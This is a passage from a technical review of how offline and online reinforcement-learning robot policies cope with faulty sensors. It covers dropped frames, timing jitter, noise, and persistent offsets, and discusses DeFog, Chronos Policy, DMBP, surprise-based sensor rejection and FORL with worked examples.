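If a sensor drops out completely, even a smooth policy is missing an input, but recent history often contains enough information to reconstruct it. Suppose the maze robot's east–west position reading disappears. Two steps ago it was 3.0, and the speed sensor has since read 0.4 and 0.5 columns per step, so the robot is at about 3.9. Similarly, a missing speed can be calculated from two successive positions. A network that receives a window of past readings can learn these calculations from data.

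A recurrent network keeps a summary of the past and rewrites it at every step, so it can lose the 3.0 in any rewrite, including those made while the input is blank. A Transformer keeps the past steps separate and gives each one a score e and a weight proportional to exp(e). If a step with a good reading has a score of 3 and two steps with gaps have scores of 0, the good reading gets about 91% of the weight. The network can therefore use the last useful reading directly and largely ignore the gaps.

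Vogt-Lowell and colleagues compared these designs on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, four walking and running tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. They trained each policy online for a million steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), using eight random seeds. Because training was online, the results are indirect evidence about offline reinforcement learning. They count eight agents but name seven: an ordinary network without memory, three recurrent or state-space models (GRU, LRU and LinOSS) and three Transformer variants (a plain one, GTrXL and UniTS). About 61% of sensors work at any moment.

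The plain Transformer had the highest median return on all four tasks when sensors failed. Memory alone doesn't explain this, because the recurrent models beat the memoryless network in only a few cases, and then by a small margin, and the other two Transformer variants also did badly. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues suggest that UniTS does badly because it processes each sensor separately for most of the computation, which makes it harder to infer one sensor's value from another's. When all sensors worked, the memoryless network was often the best, though the Transformer was ahead on HalfCheetah. Adding memory to guard against sensor failure may therefore lower returns when no sensor fails.

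The test was easier for the policies in two ways. The outages were short, so a recent good reading was nearly always available, and the policies received a flag showing whether each sensor was working. A miscalibrated sensor raises no flag, and if the offset is constant, the window contains no correct position for the policy to use.

### Masking an offline dataset

A designer can hide some of the readings in a fixed log and train the policy to produce the recorded action without them, even though the log doesn't record the consequences of acting on faulty readings. The recorded action is still a sensible target because the controller that chose it had all its readings.

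*Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) presents DeFog, a method for preparing a Decision Transformer before deployment. A Decision Transformer treats control as sequence prediction. Its input is a series of states, actions and *returns-to-go* (the reward still wanted before the episode ends), and it learns to predict the next recorded action. At deployment, the user sets a high target return, and the system subtracts rewards as it earns them. The system therefore has to measure its own reward, which many systems cannot do.

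DeFog randomly drops frames from the log, usually with a probability between 50% and 90%, and replaces each dropped frame with the last surviving one. It also gives the network that frame's age in steps. After the main training, a shorter stage on the same log adjusts only the part of the network that encodes this age and the part that outputs actions. This stage often uses the same drop rate and sometimes a higher one.

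On expert Walker2d data, DeFog's return barely fell with 80% of frames missing, while an ordinary Decision Transformer's return was close to zero once more than two-thirds were missing. Training with heavy masking did not reduce DeFog's return when all frames arrived. On expert HalfCheetah data, DeFog beat an online method built for delays when fewer than 50% of frames were dropped, but lost to it at higher drop rates. In one demonstration, a HalfCheetah agent received only its first observation and still ran smoothly for more than 24 steps, presumably because running is repetitive. Losing observations would do more harm in a maze.

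The details of the masking matter a good deal. Filling the gaps with zeros was little better than no preparation, and performance fell when Hu and colleagues withheld the age of the last frame. They also trained TD3+BC, which has no memory, on a log with half its frames masked. Its performance improved slightly on Walker2d and Hopper but collapsed on HalfCheetah, so masking evidently requires a network that can use the remaining frames.

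Hiding whole readings during training, as DeFog does, also requires a fairly clean log. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, train Decision Transformers on logs with errors in 30% of the data. A corrupted log has less redundancy, so when the states were corrupted, hiding whole readings removed information that the network needed. Randomly switching off some of the network's internal features, with a probability of 10 to 30%, worked better. They focused mainly on faulty training data, but the resulting policy also held up well when they disturbed its readings at deployment.

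DeFog handles the loss of whole frames, but a loose cable usually disables one sensor and leaves the rest working. In *Simple Masked Training Strategies Yield Control Policies That Are Robust*, Skand, Pandit and colleagues (2025) address single-sensor failures by randomly masking whole types of sensor, such as a camera, during training. They tested two-legged walking and object handling, in simulation and on physical robots, and report that the policies coped with failures of both body sensors and vision. Masking added little training time and required little extra data. The training appears to have been online, so the physical trials are stronger evidence for masking in general than for its use with offline policies.

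*MEMBOT* (Noronha and Liang, 2025) pretrains a memory network offline on masked expert demonstrations to copy the expert's action and reconstruct the observation. The paper then describes further training online. In simulated robot-arm tasks with half the observations missing, its policies kept 65–80% of peak performance, compared with 10–30% for the other policies tested.

### Randomising the timing

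Late or irregular readings are a less obvious fault, because each reading was correct when it was captured. For example, a robot arm that picks objects off a conveyor belt might see an object move two centimetres between two images. The belt is moving at 1 metre per second if the images are 20 milliseconds apart, but at 0.1 metres per second if they are 200 milliseconds apart. A policy that receives only the two images in order can't tell these cases apart.

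Wang, Clark and Song (2026), in *Chronos Policy*, give the policy the capture time of every observation and the planned execution time of every action. Their policy learns by imitation from demonstrations, with a Transformer-based diffusion model. The timestamps enter through the attention step, where the network compares a *query* vector q from one item with a *key* vector k from another. The method rotates each vector by an angle proportional to its item's time. When the network multiplies the two vectors, only the difference between the angles remains:

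(R(tᵢ)qᵢ)ᵀ(R(tⱼ)kⱼ) = qᵢᵀR(tⱼ − tᵢ)kⱼ,

where R(t) is the rotation for time t. The comparison therefore depends on the time elapsed between the two items. For a rotation with a period of two seconds, a gap of 20 milliseconds is 3.6 degrees and a gap of 200 milliseconds is 36 degrees. The network uses several periods, from 0.1 to 2 seconds.

During training, Wang and colleagues also vary each sensor's sampling rate between 12.5 and 33.3 readings per second, add delays of up to 50 milliseconds, and vary when the actions start. They can do this with recorded demonstrations because it only requires choosing different moments from a dense recording.

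They then tested the timestamps and the randomisation separately. The table gives success rates in simulation for the conveyor task and Pivoting, in which the arm uses vision and touch to tip an object upright. Under "small" variation, the timing of the camera and arm-position readings varies over the same range as in training. Under "wide" variation, those sensors give 1 to 50 readings per second, with delays of up to 100 milliseconds.

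| Policy | Conveyor, normal timing | Conveyor, small variation | Conveyor, wide variation | Pivoting, normal timing | Pivoting, wide variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diffusion policy | 73.1% | 15.6% | 0.0% | 61.6% | 43.6% |
| With randomised timing | 53.6% | 60.9% | 6.4% | 29.8% | 18.0% |
| With timestamps | 79.8% | 67.1% | 20.2% | 60.9% | 9.1% |
| With both (Chronos Policy) | 82.0% | 77.6% | 45.6% | 69.3% | 48.0% |

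On the conveyor, randomisation alone raised success from 15.6% to 60.9% under small timing variation but lowered it by almost 20 points under normal timing. On Pivoting, it halved success even under normal timing. Pivoting combines images, arm positions and forces measured at different moments, and without timestamps the policy cannot align them when their timing varies. With timestamps, randomisation helped on both tasks. The Pivoting results vary a lot between training runs, so the gap between 48.0% and 43.6% may be due to chance, but the harm from randomisation without timestamps is too large to dismiss as chance.

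The success rate also depends on how the timestamps enter the network. On the conveyor under wide variation, Wang and colleagues measured 45.6% success when they encoded timestamps as rotations and 24.0% when they added them to the content of each item.

The experiments also included three tasks on a physical robot. In one, the arm had to put a cup on a moving saucer. With both sensing and computation disturbed, Chronos Policy scored 55 out of 100 and the plain policy scored 30. Each score comes from only ten trials, but Chronos Policy scored higher in every condition of all three tasks.

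But timestamps, like other sensor readings, can be wrong. If the camera's software stamps each image when it arrives instead of when the camera captures it, the policy gets the wrong age for every image, and training with accurate timestamps won't have prepared it for that.

### Changes that nobody planned for

Alfarra and colleagues object to this kind of training because designers have to foresee the changes. The conveyor results illustrate the problem. Training with randomised timing but no timestamps gave a success rate of 60.9% when the test used the same range of timing as the training, but only 6.4% when the range was wider. Even the full Chronos Policy dropped from 77.6% to 45.6%.

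The limit isn't always that sharp. On Walker2d, RORL smoothed its policy over boxes of radius 0.07 and still averaged 91.0 when an adversary used errors of up to 0.3 to change its actions. But these errors are small compared with those from a slipped position sensor. In a maze eight columns wide, with recorded positions spread evenly across it, one standard deviation is about 2.3 columns. A radius of 0.07 standard deviations is then about a sixth of a column, and the largest test error of 0.3 is about 0.7 of a column. A robot in column 3 that reads "column 5" has an error of 0.87. Hu and colleagues leave inaccurate readings, as opposed to missing ones, to future work.

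Training for larger sensor errors can leave a memoryless policy unable to choose the right action, because the same reading may come from positions that require different actions. Suppose the designer copies the log with the column readings shifted by −2, 0 and +2, all equally common, and trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions. When the reading is "column 5", the robot may be in column 7, 5 or 3. If the log records a push west in column 7, north in column 5 and east in column 3, the policy with the smallest average squared error averages the three, so east and west cancel and it pushes north at a third of the normal strength. This push is cautious, but its direction is wrong in two of the three columns. A policy that can represent several possible actions would instead pick one of the three directions at random, and would still be wrong two times out of three.

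RORL has a milder form of this drawback. Yang and colleagues found that smoothing against the worst state in the box, instead of the average one, made the policy more conservative under small errors and more robust under large ones. On Walker2d, the policy they trained for large errors scored about 94 under random noise of every strength, so it must have scored about the same with clean readings. Their policy with smaller boxes scored 102.4 with clean readings. The two policies also differed in other settings, so box size may not account for the whole gap.

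DeFog and Chronos Policy had no such drawback, even though their training conditions varied far more. Both receive a signal that identifies the current conditions. DeFog receives the age of the last frame, and Chronos Policy receives timestamps. The network can therefore learn one behaviour for fresh readings and another for stale ones. Without the signal, it has to learn a single behaviour for both, which probably explains why randomised timing alone did so much harm on Pivoting. Preparation suits dropped frames, dead sensors that the system can detect, and delays with reliable clocks, because engineers know that these faults will happen and the robot can usually tell when they do.

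A single reading doesn't show whether it contains a constant offset, so a memoryless policy can't improve on the compromise. A policy with memory could do better by using evidence from earlier steps, such as a push north that failed even though the reading placed the robot at column 5, where there is an opening. The network would then be estimating the offset internally, and could do so only as well as the robot's movements and readings allow.

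## Removing noise from observations before the policy sees them

A separate component can estimate the true state and pass it to the policy, which then needs neither memory nor training on sensor faults. The policy doesn't change, so earlier test results still apply when the estimates are accurate. Engineers still have to test the estimator and policy together, because a wrong estimate leads to a wrong action, which changes the next reading.

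In 2024, Yang and Xu presented the Diffusion Model-Based Predictor (DMBP), to their knowledge the first denoising method for offline policies that act on numerical readings. They train DMBP only on clean logs and use the same model with five different base policies. In their released code, the base policy does not affect DMBP's training and is used only to check its progress. An engineer can therefore replace the policy without retraining DMBP, or add DMBP to a robot already in service if the log still exists. Yang and Xu also argue that denoising avoids the excessive caution of policies smoothed against worst-case errors.

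### From a noisy reading to a state estimate

At each step, DMBP's network receives the noisy reading, the robot's last action and its own estimates for the previous few steps (four in the walking and running tasks). Suppose the last estimate put the maze robot at 2.6 columns, and the robot's last push should have moved it by 0.4, to 3.0. If the sensor now reads 3.10, the reading is probably about 0.1 too high.

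An image generator starts from pure noise, but DMBP starts from the reading, which is already a mixture of the true state and some noise. The training blends are √cᵢ·s + √(1 − cᵢ)·ε, here of a true state s and standard Gaussian noise ε, and cᵢ shrinks with each noising step i. A reading with noise of standard deviation σ is o = s + σε. Multiplying it by √cᵢ gives √cᵢ·s + √cᵢ·σε, which is the same as the training blend if

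σ = √((1 − cᵢ) / cᵢ).

So the noise level determines where the reading enters the chain, and DMBP runs the denoising steps from there down to zero. With the settings Yang and Xu list, this formula gives 4 steps for σ ≈ 0.05, 7 for σ ≈ 0.10 and 9 for σ ≈ 0.15. The denoising chain has only ten steps and ends at σ ≈ 0.17, just above the highest noise level in their tests, where c is still 0.97.

With σ = 0.1, denoising the reading of 3.10 starts at step 7. If the network predicts a noise value of 0.9 there, removing it all at once would give 3.10 − 0.105 × 0.9 ≈ 3.01. DMBP instead removes the noise gradually, predicting it again at every step and adding a little fresh noise at all but the last. It does this 50 times in parallel and averages the results, because a single sample can produce a state unlike any in the data.

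When Yang and Xu fed all the inputs into an ordinary network together, it predicted the noise poorly. They attribute this partly to the last estimate being much more informative than older ones. In their final design, one network summarises the recent estimates, and a second network receives that summary and a separate copy of the last estimate.

### Training the corrector on its own mistakes

This network would ordinarily be trained with true past states from the log as input. At deployment it has only its own past estimates, so a small error in one estimate affects the next, and its training inputs contained no such errors.

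Yang and Xu's training loss addresses this by covering M successive steps of a recorded run. At the first step the network gets the true history and has to predict the noise that training added to the state. Its prediction gives an estimate of that state, and this estimate replaces the true state in the history for the next step. The loss is

L = ‖ε̂ₜ − εₜ‖² + ‖ε̂ₜ₊₁ − εₜ₊₁‖² + … + ‖ε̂ₜ₊ₘ₋₁ − εₜ₊ₘ₋₁‖²,

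where m = M, ε is the added noise and ε̂ the prediction. Only the first prediction uses a fully correct history. To save time, training recovers each estimate in one go, as in the example with 3.01, instead of running the whole chain.

With M = 1, the loss is the ordinary one. On expert data from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, errors accumulated severely with this loss, and the problem grew worse as training went on. Performance improved with larger M and levelled off at 6, which Yang and Xu then used for Hopper. With a history of four states, M = 6 means that the last two predictions depend entirely on the network's own estimates, as they would at deployment. For HalfCheetah they chose M = 2, so at most one of the four past states is an estimate. Yang and Xu chose these values for performance, but training on HalfCheetah therefore resembles deployment much less closely.

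### Scores with noisy readings

Yang and Xu tested DMBP on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d from D4RL. The base policies came from CQL, TD3+BC, DQL, RORL and BCQ, an early offline method that restricts the policy to actions similar to the recorded ones. Some of the logs came from an expert. Others, called "medium-replay", contain everything a policy did in training until it performed moderately well, so they cover a wider range of states.

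The table gives normalised scores under Gaussian noise for DQL and RORL. Each score averages 100 test runs.

| Task and data | Noise | DQL, clean | DQL, noisy | DQL with DMBP | RORL, clean | RORL, noisy | RORL with DMBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, expert | 0.10 | 92.9 | 3.3 | 39.8 | 108.5 | 3.7 | 32.8 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 0.15 | 47.7 | 24.2 | 44.6 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 58.4 |
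| Hopper, expert | 0.10 | 104.9 | 24.0 | 56.1 | 110.4 | 24.1 | 37.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 0.15 | 95.7 | 17.9 | 72.2 | 103.1 | 51.1 | 104.2 |
| Walker2d, expert | 0.15 | 109.6 | 30.5 | 94.5 | 104.8 | 81.6 | 84.5 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 0.15 | 93.1 | 19.2 | 91.3 | 88.7 | 89.4 | 89.0 |

On medium-replay data, DMBP recovers most of the score lost to noise. With DMBP, the expert policies for HalfCheetah and Hopper still score far below their noise-free levels, even though the noise is smaller. A likely reason is that an expert log covers few states. DMBP learns from the same log as the policy, so both have to extrapolate when the agent strays from those states.

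RORL's smoothing was already enough for Walker2d on medium-replay data, so adding DMBP makes no difference there. On Hopper, the two methods work well together. The noise levels are not comparable with those in RORL's own tests, because Yang and Xu add noise to the raw readings, while RORL's tests rescaled each reading first.

DMBP was also tested against uniform noise and the same two kinds of adversary as in RORL's tests. The adversaries drew 20 noisy readings, ran each through DMBP and picked the one with the worst result, so they took DMBP's corrections into account. A gradient search might have found more damaging readings. With these three disturbances, DMBP raised the score in 84 of 90 combinations of task, data and policy. Four of the six exceptions were with RORL, including the largest, a fall from 79.8 to 59.4 on Hopper. Both scores vary by more than 20 points between runs, so some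 of that fall may be due to chance.

The published scores for clean readings are for the base policies alone. They don't show whether leaving the corrector running lowers performance when the sensors are working properly, as they would be on most robots most of the time.

### Filling in missing readings

DMBP can also fill in missing readings, using a technique from image repair. To do this, it starts from pure noise and uses a longer chain of 100 steps. At each step, it sets the working sensors' entries to their actual readings plus the amount of noise appropriate to that step, and the network fills in the missing entries. Because the two parts may not fit together at first, DMBP adds one step's worth of noise back to the combined state and denoises it again, several times, before moving to the next step. More repetitions can improve the fit but take longer to compute.

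Yang and Xu removed one to five readings, out of 11 for Hopper and 17 for each of the other two robots. When they removed several readings, they tested 30 random combinations, with ten runs each. On medium-replay data, policies with DMBP performed almost as well as with complete readings. This is a harder test than brief dropouts because the readings stayed missing for the rest of the run. But the first observation of each run was complete, and the procedure needs a list of which sensors are missing.

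### Why a lasting offset gets through

Noise removal works because errors at different steps are unrelated. In a simplified corrector, the new estimate is a weighted average of two numbers, the position expected from the last estimate and action (weight w) and the sensor reading (weight 1 − w). If the expected movement is exactly right, the error e of the estimate follows

eₜ = w·eₜ₋₁ + (1 − w)·(error of the reading).

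With independent noise of standard deviation σ, the long-run standard deviation of e is σ·√((1 − w)/(1 + w)). For w = 0.8 this is σ/3, so the corrector removes two-thirds of the noise. With a constant offset b and a correct starting estimate, the error is b·(1 − wᵗ) after t steps. For w = 0.8, the estimate contains 20% of the offset after one step, 67% after five and 89% after ten, and in the long run the corrector removes none of it.

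Taking the starting estimate from the sensor does no better. The error is b from the beginning and stays b at every later step, whatever the weight w, because w·b + (1 − w)·b = b. The estimates agree perfectly with the readings and with the robot's movements, even though they are all wrong by the same amount.

DMBP is more flexible than this average. Its network could learn, for example, that no robot in the log was ever inside a wall. But its training draws new noise at every step, so it includes no examples of an error that persists. Five readings in a row that are each two columns east of the expected position would suggest a sensor error, but this pattern is missing from DMBP's input because the method stores its past estimates and discards the raw readings. DMBP also averages 50 samples, which removes a diffusion model's ability to represent several distant places at once.

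Yang and Xu's derivation assumes that the robot knows its first state exactly. This is a modest simplification for noise, but it removes the problem of a constant offset. If the true first state is s₁ and the first reading is o₁, the offset is b = o₁ − s₁, and subtracting b from each later reading corrects it. Ada and colleagues found that DMBP did poorly in their offset tests when they used it in the obvious way, because it relies on true initial states.

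Ada and colleagues also found DMBP's noise setting hard to choose, because someone must set the number of denoising steps for each scale and type of noise. When they combined DMBP with a forecaster of the offsets, the best setting was 0.15 in the medium Maze2D task, 0.25 in the large one, 0.5 in AntMaze umaze and 0.05 in the kitchen. They picked these settings by comparing scores at test time, which favors DMBP because a deployed robot without rewards could not make that comparison.

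### Later denoising methods

*Learning Causal States Under Partial Observability and Perturbation* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2025) also treats a noisy reading as a clean one that has already gone through δ noising steps of the diffusion chain. Its method, CaDiff, adds only the remaining steps of noise during training but runs the denoising over the full chain, so it removes the sensor noise as well. CaDiff also denoises rewards and learns to discard parts of the state that affect neither rewards nor what happens next.

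In six simulated robot tasks, CaDiff's returns were at least 14.18% higher than those of the methods Li and colleagues compared it with. Denoising the state helped much more than denoising the reward. However, they trained the agents online, using soft actor-critic. CaDiff also assumes that noise is independent from step to step, and the user must set δ, so it addresses neither of DMBP's main difficulties with offsets.

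*Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* reports that, for agents that play Atari games from images, too few denoising steps left the agent vulnerable, while extra steps only slowed it down. These agents may tolerate the denoiser's side effects because they learn their final policy with it already in place. A policy trained beforehand on clean readings has not been trained to handle those effects. A faster variant of the denoiser did better under small disturbances but lost performance in Pong under large ones.

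Other recent work applies diffusion to different kinds of error. *ADG* (Liu, Yang et al., 2025) repairs the training log itself, which could give a corrector cleaner data to learn from but does nothing about a sensor that changes later. *Fairness Begins with State* (2026) uses a diffusion model to clean up a recommender system's estimate of what a user likes. The system's choice of which items to show distorts that estimate, so the error is systematic, like a sensor offset. The model nevertheless trains with added Gaussian noise, and the argument about averaging gives some reason to doubt that this noise is a good substitute for systematic error.

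### Rejecting a faulty sensor

If a camera is covered in mud, ignoring it may be better than cleaning up its images. Engineers have long handled such faults by measuring the same quantity with several sensors and shutting off the one that disagrees with the rest. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, look for faults without duplicate sensors by using an agent's *world model*, a network that learns to predict how the agent's surroundings will change.

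The agents use the world model DreamerV3. At each step it produces a probability distribution p over possible situations from the history alone, and a distribution q that also uses the new readings. The surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q‖p). Suppose the history gives a 90% chance that the road ahead is clear. If a camera image lowers this to 5%, the surprise is 0.05·ln(0.05/0.9) + 0.95·ln(0.95/0.1) ≈ 2.0. If a laser scan lowers it only to 85%, the surprise is about 0.01.

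The agent looks for the combination of sensors that produces the least surprise and acts on their readings. It must first train with sensors randomly missing, because otherwise a missing sensor would itself cause surprise. Trying every combination of 20 sensors would take over a million checks, so Zollicoffer and colleagues use a shortcut in which the number of checks grows much more slowly as sensors are added. In their tests, the shortcut performed about as well as the full search.

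The method's tests used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and covered a stop-sign task, a right turn and four-lane driving. Up to five sensors failed at once, with faults such as glare, blocked views, jitter and late images. In the stop-sign task, the agents kept earning high rewards as more sensors failed, and did about as well under Gaussian noise as an agent trained on that noise. They were also the most robust in three navigation tasks from another simulator, Safety Gymnasium. At least one sensor always worked, though, so the agents always had some reliable input.

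With only one sensor, the method cannot switch to another, so it measures how badly the world model reconstructs each image without using the history. If the error is more than five standard deviations above normal, it tries to denoise the image and checks again. If the image still fails, the agent ignores it and continues from the world model's prediction. In four-lane driving, this gave the highest scores for every type of noise tested. Corrupting a larger share of the images did more harm than making the corruption stronger, presumably because the agent can replace a few bad images with predictions but drifts off course when it has to rely on predictions for long.

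Zollicoffer and colleagues also applied the single-sensor method to Cosmos, a model that generates video, with 75% of the input frames corrupted. The average quality score of the predicted video rose from 0.755 to 0.810, but no agent acted on the video.

These agents learned online, so the driving results are only indirect evidence for offline policies. A world model can be trained on a log, but if the log covers few situations, ordinary ones missing from it would be surprising. A more basic problem is that real events can be as surprising as sensor faults. If a child runs into the road, a rule that picks the least surprising sensors could discard the only camera that shows the child. The method allows some sensors to be marked as required, which would prevent them from being discarded this way but would also keep them in use when they fail.

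A constant offset would probably go undetected if it was there from the start of the run, because the history would already contain it and each new reading would fit the previous ones. The single-sensor test would also miss it if the shifted reading looked normal. An unexpected collision would raise the surprise score, but the score would not give the size or direction of the offset.

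## Inferring a persistent sensor offset from movement and forecasts

A collision can, however, narrow down the offset. If the maze robot's sensor reads "column 5", where the wall to the north has an opening, but the robot hits the wall when it tries to move north, it must be in a column where the wall is solid. If the only such columns are 3 and 8, the offset is +2 or −3. If the sensor has read about two columns too high in most recent episodes, column 3 is the better guess.

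FORL, which Ada and colleagues presented at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, automates this kind of reasoning. A diffusion model generates possible true states consistent with the robot's recent movements, and a forecaster predicts the current offset from past ones. FORL combines the two into a state estimate for the base policy.

### Episodes with an unknown offset

All of FORL's training data come from a time when the sensors were accurate. After deployment, the robot goes through a sequence of episodes. In episode j, its reading at step t is

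oₜ = sₜ + bʲ,

where bʲ contains one offset for each sensor reading. The offsets change only between episodes. They don't depend on what the robot does, and the readings contain no other noise.

The first reading of an episode doesn't reveal the offset, because the robot's starting place is chosen uniformly at random. FORL therefore can't rely on a known first state the way DMBP does.

Suppose a technician services a robot arm every Sunday and works out how far off each joint sensor was on each of the past seven days. On Monday, the robot has the offsets up to Sunday, but it must work through the next week without learning any new ones. More generally, the system knows the offsets of C past episodes and then faces a block of P episodes whose offsets stay hidden until the block ends. Ada and colleagues note that keeping one offset per episode takes little storage and may be possible even where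 privacy rules forbid keeping the full readings.

### Generating candidate states from movement

FORL works with the differences between successive readings, in which a constant offset cancels. It keeps the last w differences, each with the action that came before it, in a window

τ = [(oₜ₋w₊₁ − oₜ₋w, aₜ₋w), …, (oₜ − oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)].

The diffusion model learns which true states can come at the end of such a window. Each training example is a window from the clean log together with the true state sₜ at its end. Training adds random noise ε to that state and asks the network to predict the noise, given the window and the noising step n. The loss is

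L(θ) = E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(√cₙ·sₜ + √(1 − cₙ)·ε, τ, n)‖² ],

where ε_θ is the network's prediction, cₙ sets the proportions of state and noise, and E is the average over windows, noising steps and random noise. The training needs no examples of offsets, because a window with an offset is identical to one without.

FORL starts each sample from pure noise, whereas DMBP starts from the current reading. FORL's noise schedule ends at c = e^(−5.05) ≈ 0.006, so the last blend is almost all noise. The diffusion model receives only the movements, not the reading, so a reading that is five columns too high can't bias the candidates towards it.

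Repeated sampling gives several candidates because the same movements can fit several places. Suppose the log contains the same window twice, ending once in column 1 and once in column 6. While a sample is still mostly noise, it could end in either column, so the network's prediction falls between them. As the noise is removed, the sample is by chance slightly closer to one column, and the next predictions move it further that way, so some samples end near column 1 and others near column 6. In a maze example from Ada and colleagues, where the robot moves north for three steps and then hits a wall, the candidates fall into four separate regions.

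The method also works without corridors, for example on a robot arm. If an arm one metre long turns by 0.01 radians, its gripper moves one centimetre north when the arm points east, and one centimetre west when it points north. Together, the changes in the joint and gripper readings therefore show which way the arm points, even if both readings have unknown offsets.

Ada and colleagues generate 50 candidates at each step, with 10 or 20 denoising steps. The window covers 128 steps in Maze2D, 256 in AntMaze, 64 in the OGBench cube task and 32 in the kitchen. They chose these settings using the diffusion model's loss on clean data, which a developer could do before deployment. Using 32 candidates instead of 50 barely changed the scores.

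Learning from the log's actions may cause a problem, though this concern is my own. Suppose robots in the log visited columns 3 and 5 equally often, and pushed north on 20% of visits to column 3 and 80% of visits to column 5. If the push has the same result in both columns, a model trained on this log will assign an 80% probability to column 5 after a push north. That is correct for the log, where the controller acted on the true column. At deployment, however, the policy may have pushed north only because the state estimate was column 5. The push is then no evidence about the true column, and the probability should be 50%. The diffusion model could therefore reinforce a wrong estimate until a movement contradicts it. The effect is probably mild in Maze2D, because the log's planner headed for random goals and so pushed in many directions from each place. It could be stronger with expert data,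 where each state has one typical action.

### Forecasting the offset

The movements may fit several candidate offsets, so FORL also uses the record of past offsets. Its forecaster is *Lag-Llama* (Rasul, Ashok and colleagues, 2023), a general-purpose model that FORL uses without further training. Lag-Llama was trained on 7,965 time series covering energy, transport, economics, nature, air quality and cloud computing.

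For each point in a series, Lag-Llama's input includes earlier values at fixed distances in time, such as a day or a week before, and features of the date. These inputs help it pick up daily and weekly patterns. It outputs a Student's t-distribution for the next value, which is a bell curve with heavier tails than a Gaussian. To forecast several values, Lag-Llama draws one from this distribution, adds it to the history and predicts again. Repeating the whole procedure gives another possible future. These futures usually spread further apart later in the block, so the offset is harder to predict in the last episode than in the first.

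Lag-Llama's forecasts are reasonable but not exceptional when it hasn't been trained on the series in question. On seven datasets that Rasul and colleagues held out, it had an average rank of 6.7 among 15 entries, most of them models trained on the dataset they had to predict. Further training on each dataset improved its average rank to 2.8. A company with a long record of its own sensors' offsets might therefore get better forecasts than those FORL used by training Lag-Llama further on that record.

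Lag-Llama handles one series at a time, so FORL forecasts each sensor's offset separately. These forecasts can't use correlations between sensors, such as when a hot day shifts two joint sensors in the same direction.

### Running an episode

FORL's procedure at deployment is as follows.

1. Before a block of P episodes, Lag-Llama draws a set of possible offsets for each sensor and each episode.
2. When an episode starts, FORL subtracts the mean of that episode's forecasts from the first reading, and the policy acts on the result.
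3. After each action, FORL adds the new movement and the action to the window and drops the oldest pair.
4. While the episode is still too short to fill the window, FORL continues to subtract the mean forecast.
5. Once the window is full, the diffusion model generates 50 candidate states. FORL also subtracts each forecast offset from the current reading, which gives a set of forecast states. It combines the two sets into one state estimate.
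6. The policy acts on that estimate, and steps 3 to 6 repeat until the episode ends.

In Maze2D, the policy therefore depends entirely on the forecast for the first 128 steps. If the mean forecast is two columns out, the robot behaves as it would with a two-column offset, and it may be well off its route when the diffusion model takes over. Its movements during those steps are still correct evidence about where it is. A shorter window would allow an earlier correction but would contain fewer turns and collisions. Ada and colleagues tried only 128 and 256 steps in the mazes.

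FORL makes a new estimate at every step and doesn't record which offset it chose at the previous step. When the offset is constant, this discards some evidence, since the offset that fitted best ten steps ago should still fit now. It also means FORL can respond if the offset changes during an episode, which Ada and colleagues test separately.

### Matching candidates to forecasts

The forecasts typically form one broad group around a central value, while the candidates can form several narrow groups far apart. FORL combines them with a rule called *dimension-wise closest match*. Let x₁, …, x_k be the candidate states and y₁, …, y_l the forecast states. For each coordinate d, the estimate is

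z_d = y_{j*,d}, where j* = arg minⱼ minᵢ |x_{i,d} − y_{j,d}|.

FORL compares every forecast value for that coordinate with every candidate value and keeps the forecast value from the closest pair.

In an example made up for this report, the diffusion model generates three candidate positions, (1, 1), (1, 5) and (6, 1). FORL subtracts the forecast offsets from the sensor reading and gets 4.0, 5.8 and 7.5 for the first coordinate and 0.7, 2.4 and 3.8 for the second.

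| Coordinate | Forecast value | Closest candidate value | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.0 | 6 | 2.0 |
| First | 5.8 | 6 | 0.2 |
| First | 7.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Second | 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Second | 2.4 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Second | 3.8 | 5 | 1.2 |

The smallest distances are 0.2 and 0.3, so the estimate is (5.8, 0.7), close to the candidate (6, 1). The mean forecast alone would have given about (5.8, 2.3), more than one cell away from that candidate in the second coordinate. The movements are needed to correct this error, while the forecast rules out the two candidates on the left.

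Matching each coordinate separately can also produce an estimate far from every candidate. Suppose the forecast values for the second coordinate are 0.7 and 4.9, and everything else stays the same. FORL keeps 4.9 because it is only 0.1 from the candidate value 5, while 0.7 is 0.3 from the candidate value 1. The estimate becomes (5.8, 4.9), which could be inside a wall. Its first coordinate comes from a match with (6, 1) and its second from a match with (1, 5), but the robot's movements have ruled out (6, 5).

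A rule that treats each candidate as a whole would avoid this mistake. For each candidate, it could find the closest forecast value in each coordinate and add up the squared distances, then choose the candidate with the lowest total. The total is 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.13 for (6, 1) and about 9 for each of the other two, so the estimate is again (5.8, 0.7). This takes little extra computation, but Ada and colleagues did not include it among the alternatives they tested.

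The closest match also doesn't directly account for how many forecasts support a value. In the second example, FORL would still choose 4.9 if twenty forecasts lay at 0.7 and only one at 4.9. The counts still matter indirectly when the samples are spread out, because close pairs are more common where both sets have many members. Suppose the candidates split evenly between columns 3 and 7, and the forecasts are three times as dense around column 3. The closest pair will then be near column 3 about three times out of four. Ada and colleagues show on artificial data that, with ideal sampling, the rule approximately draws from the product of the two distributions, which is the standard way to combine two independent sources of evidence. Such a draw is random, so in this example the estimate would be in column 7, the less likely place, about a quarter of the time.

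Lag-Llama's heavy-tailed forecasts make such choices more likely. For a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, about 6% of samples fall more than three scale units from the centre, compared with 0.3% for a Gaussian. A few extreme forecasts are harmless when FORL averages them, but under closest match, a single one next to a wrong candidate can determine the estimate.

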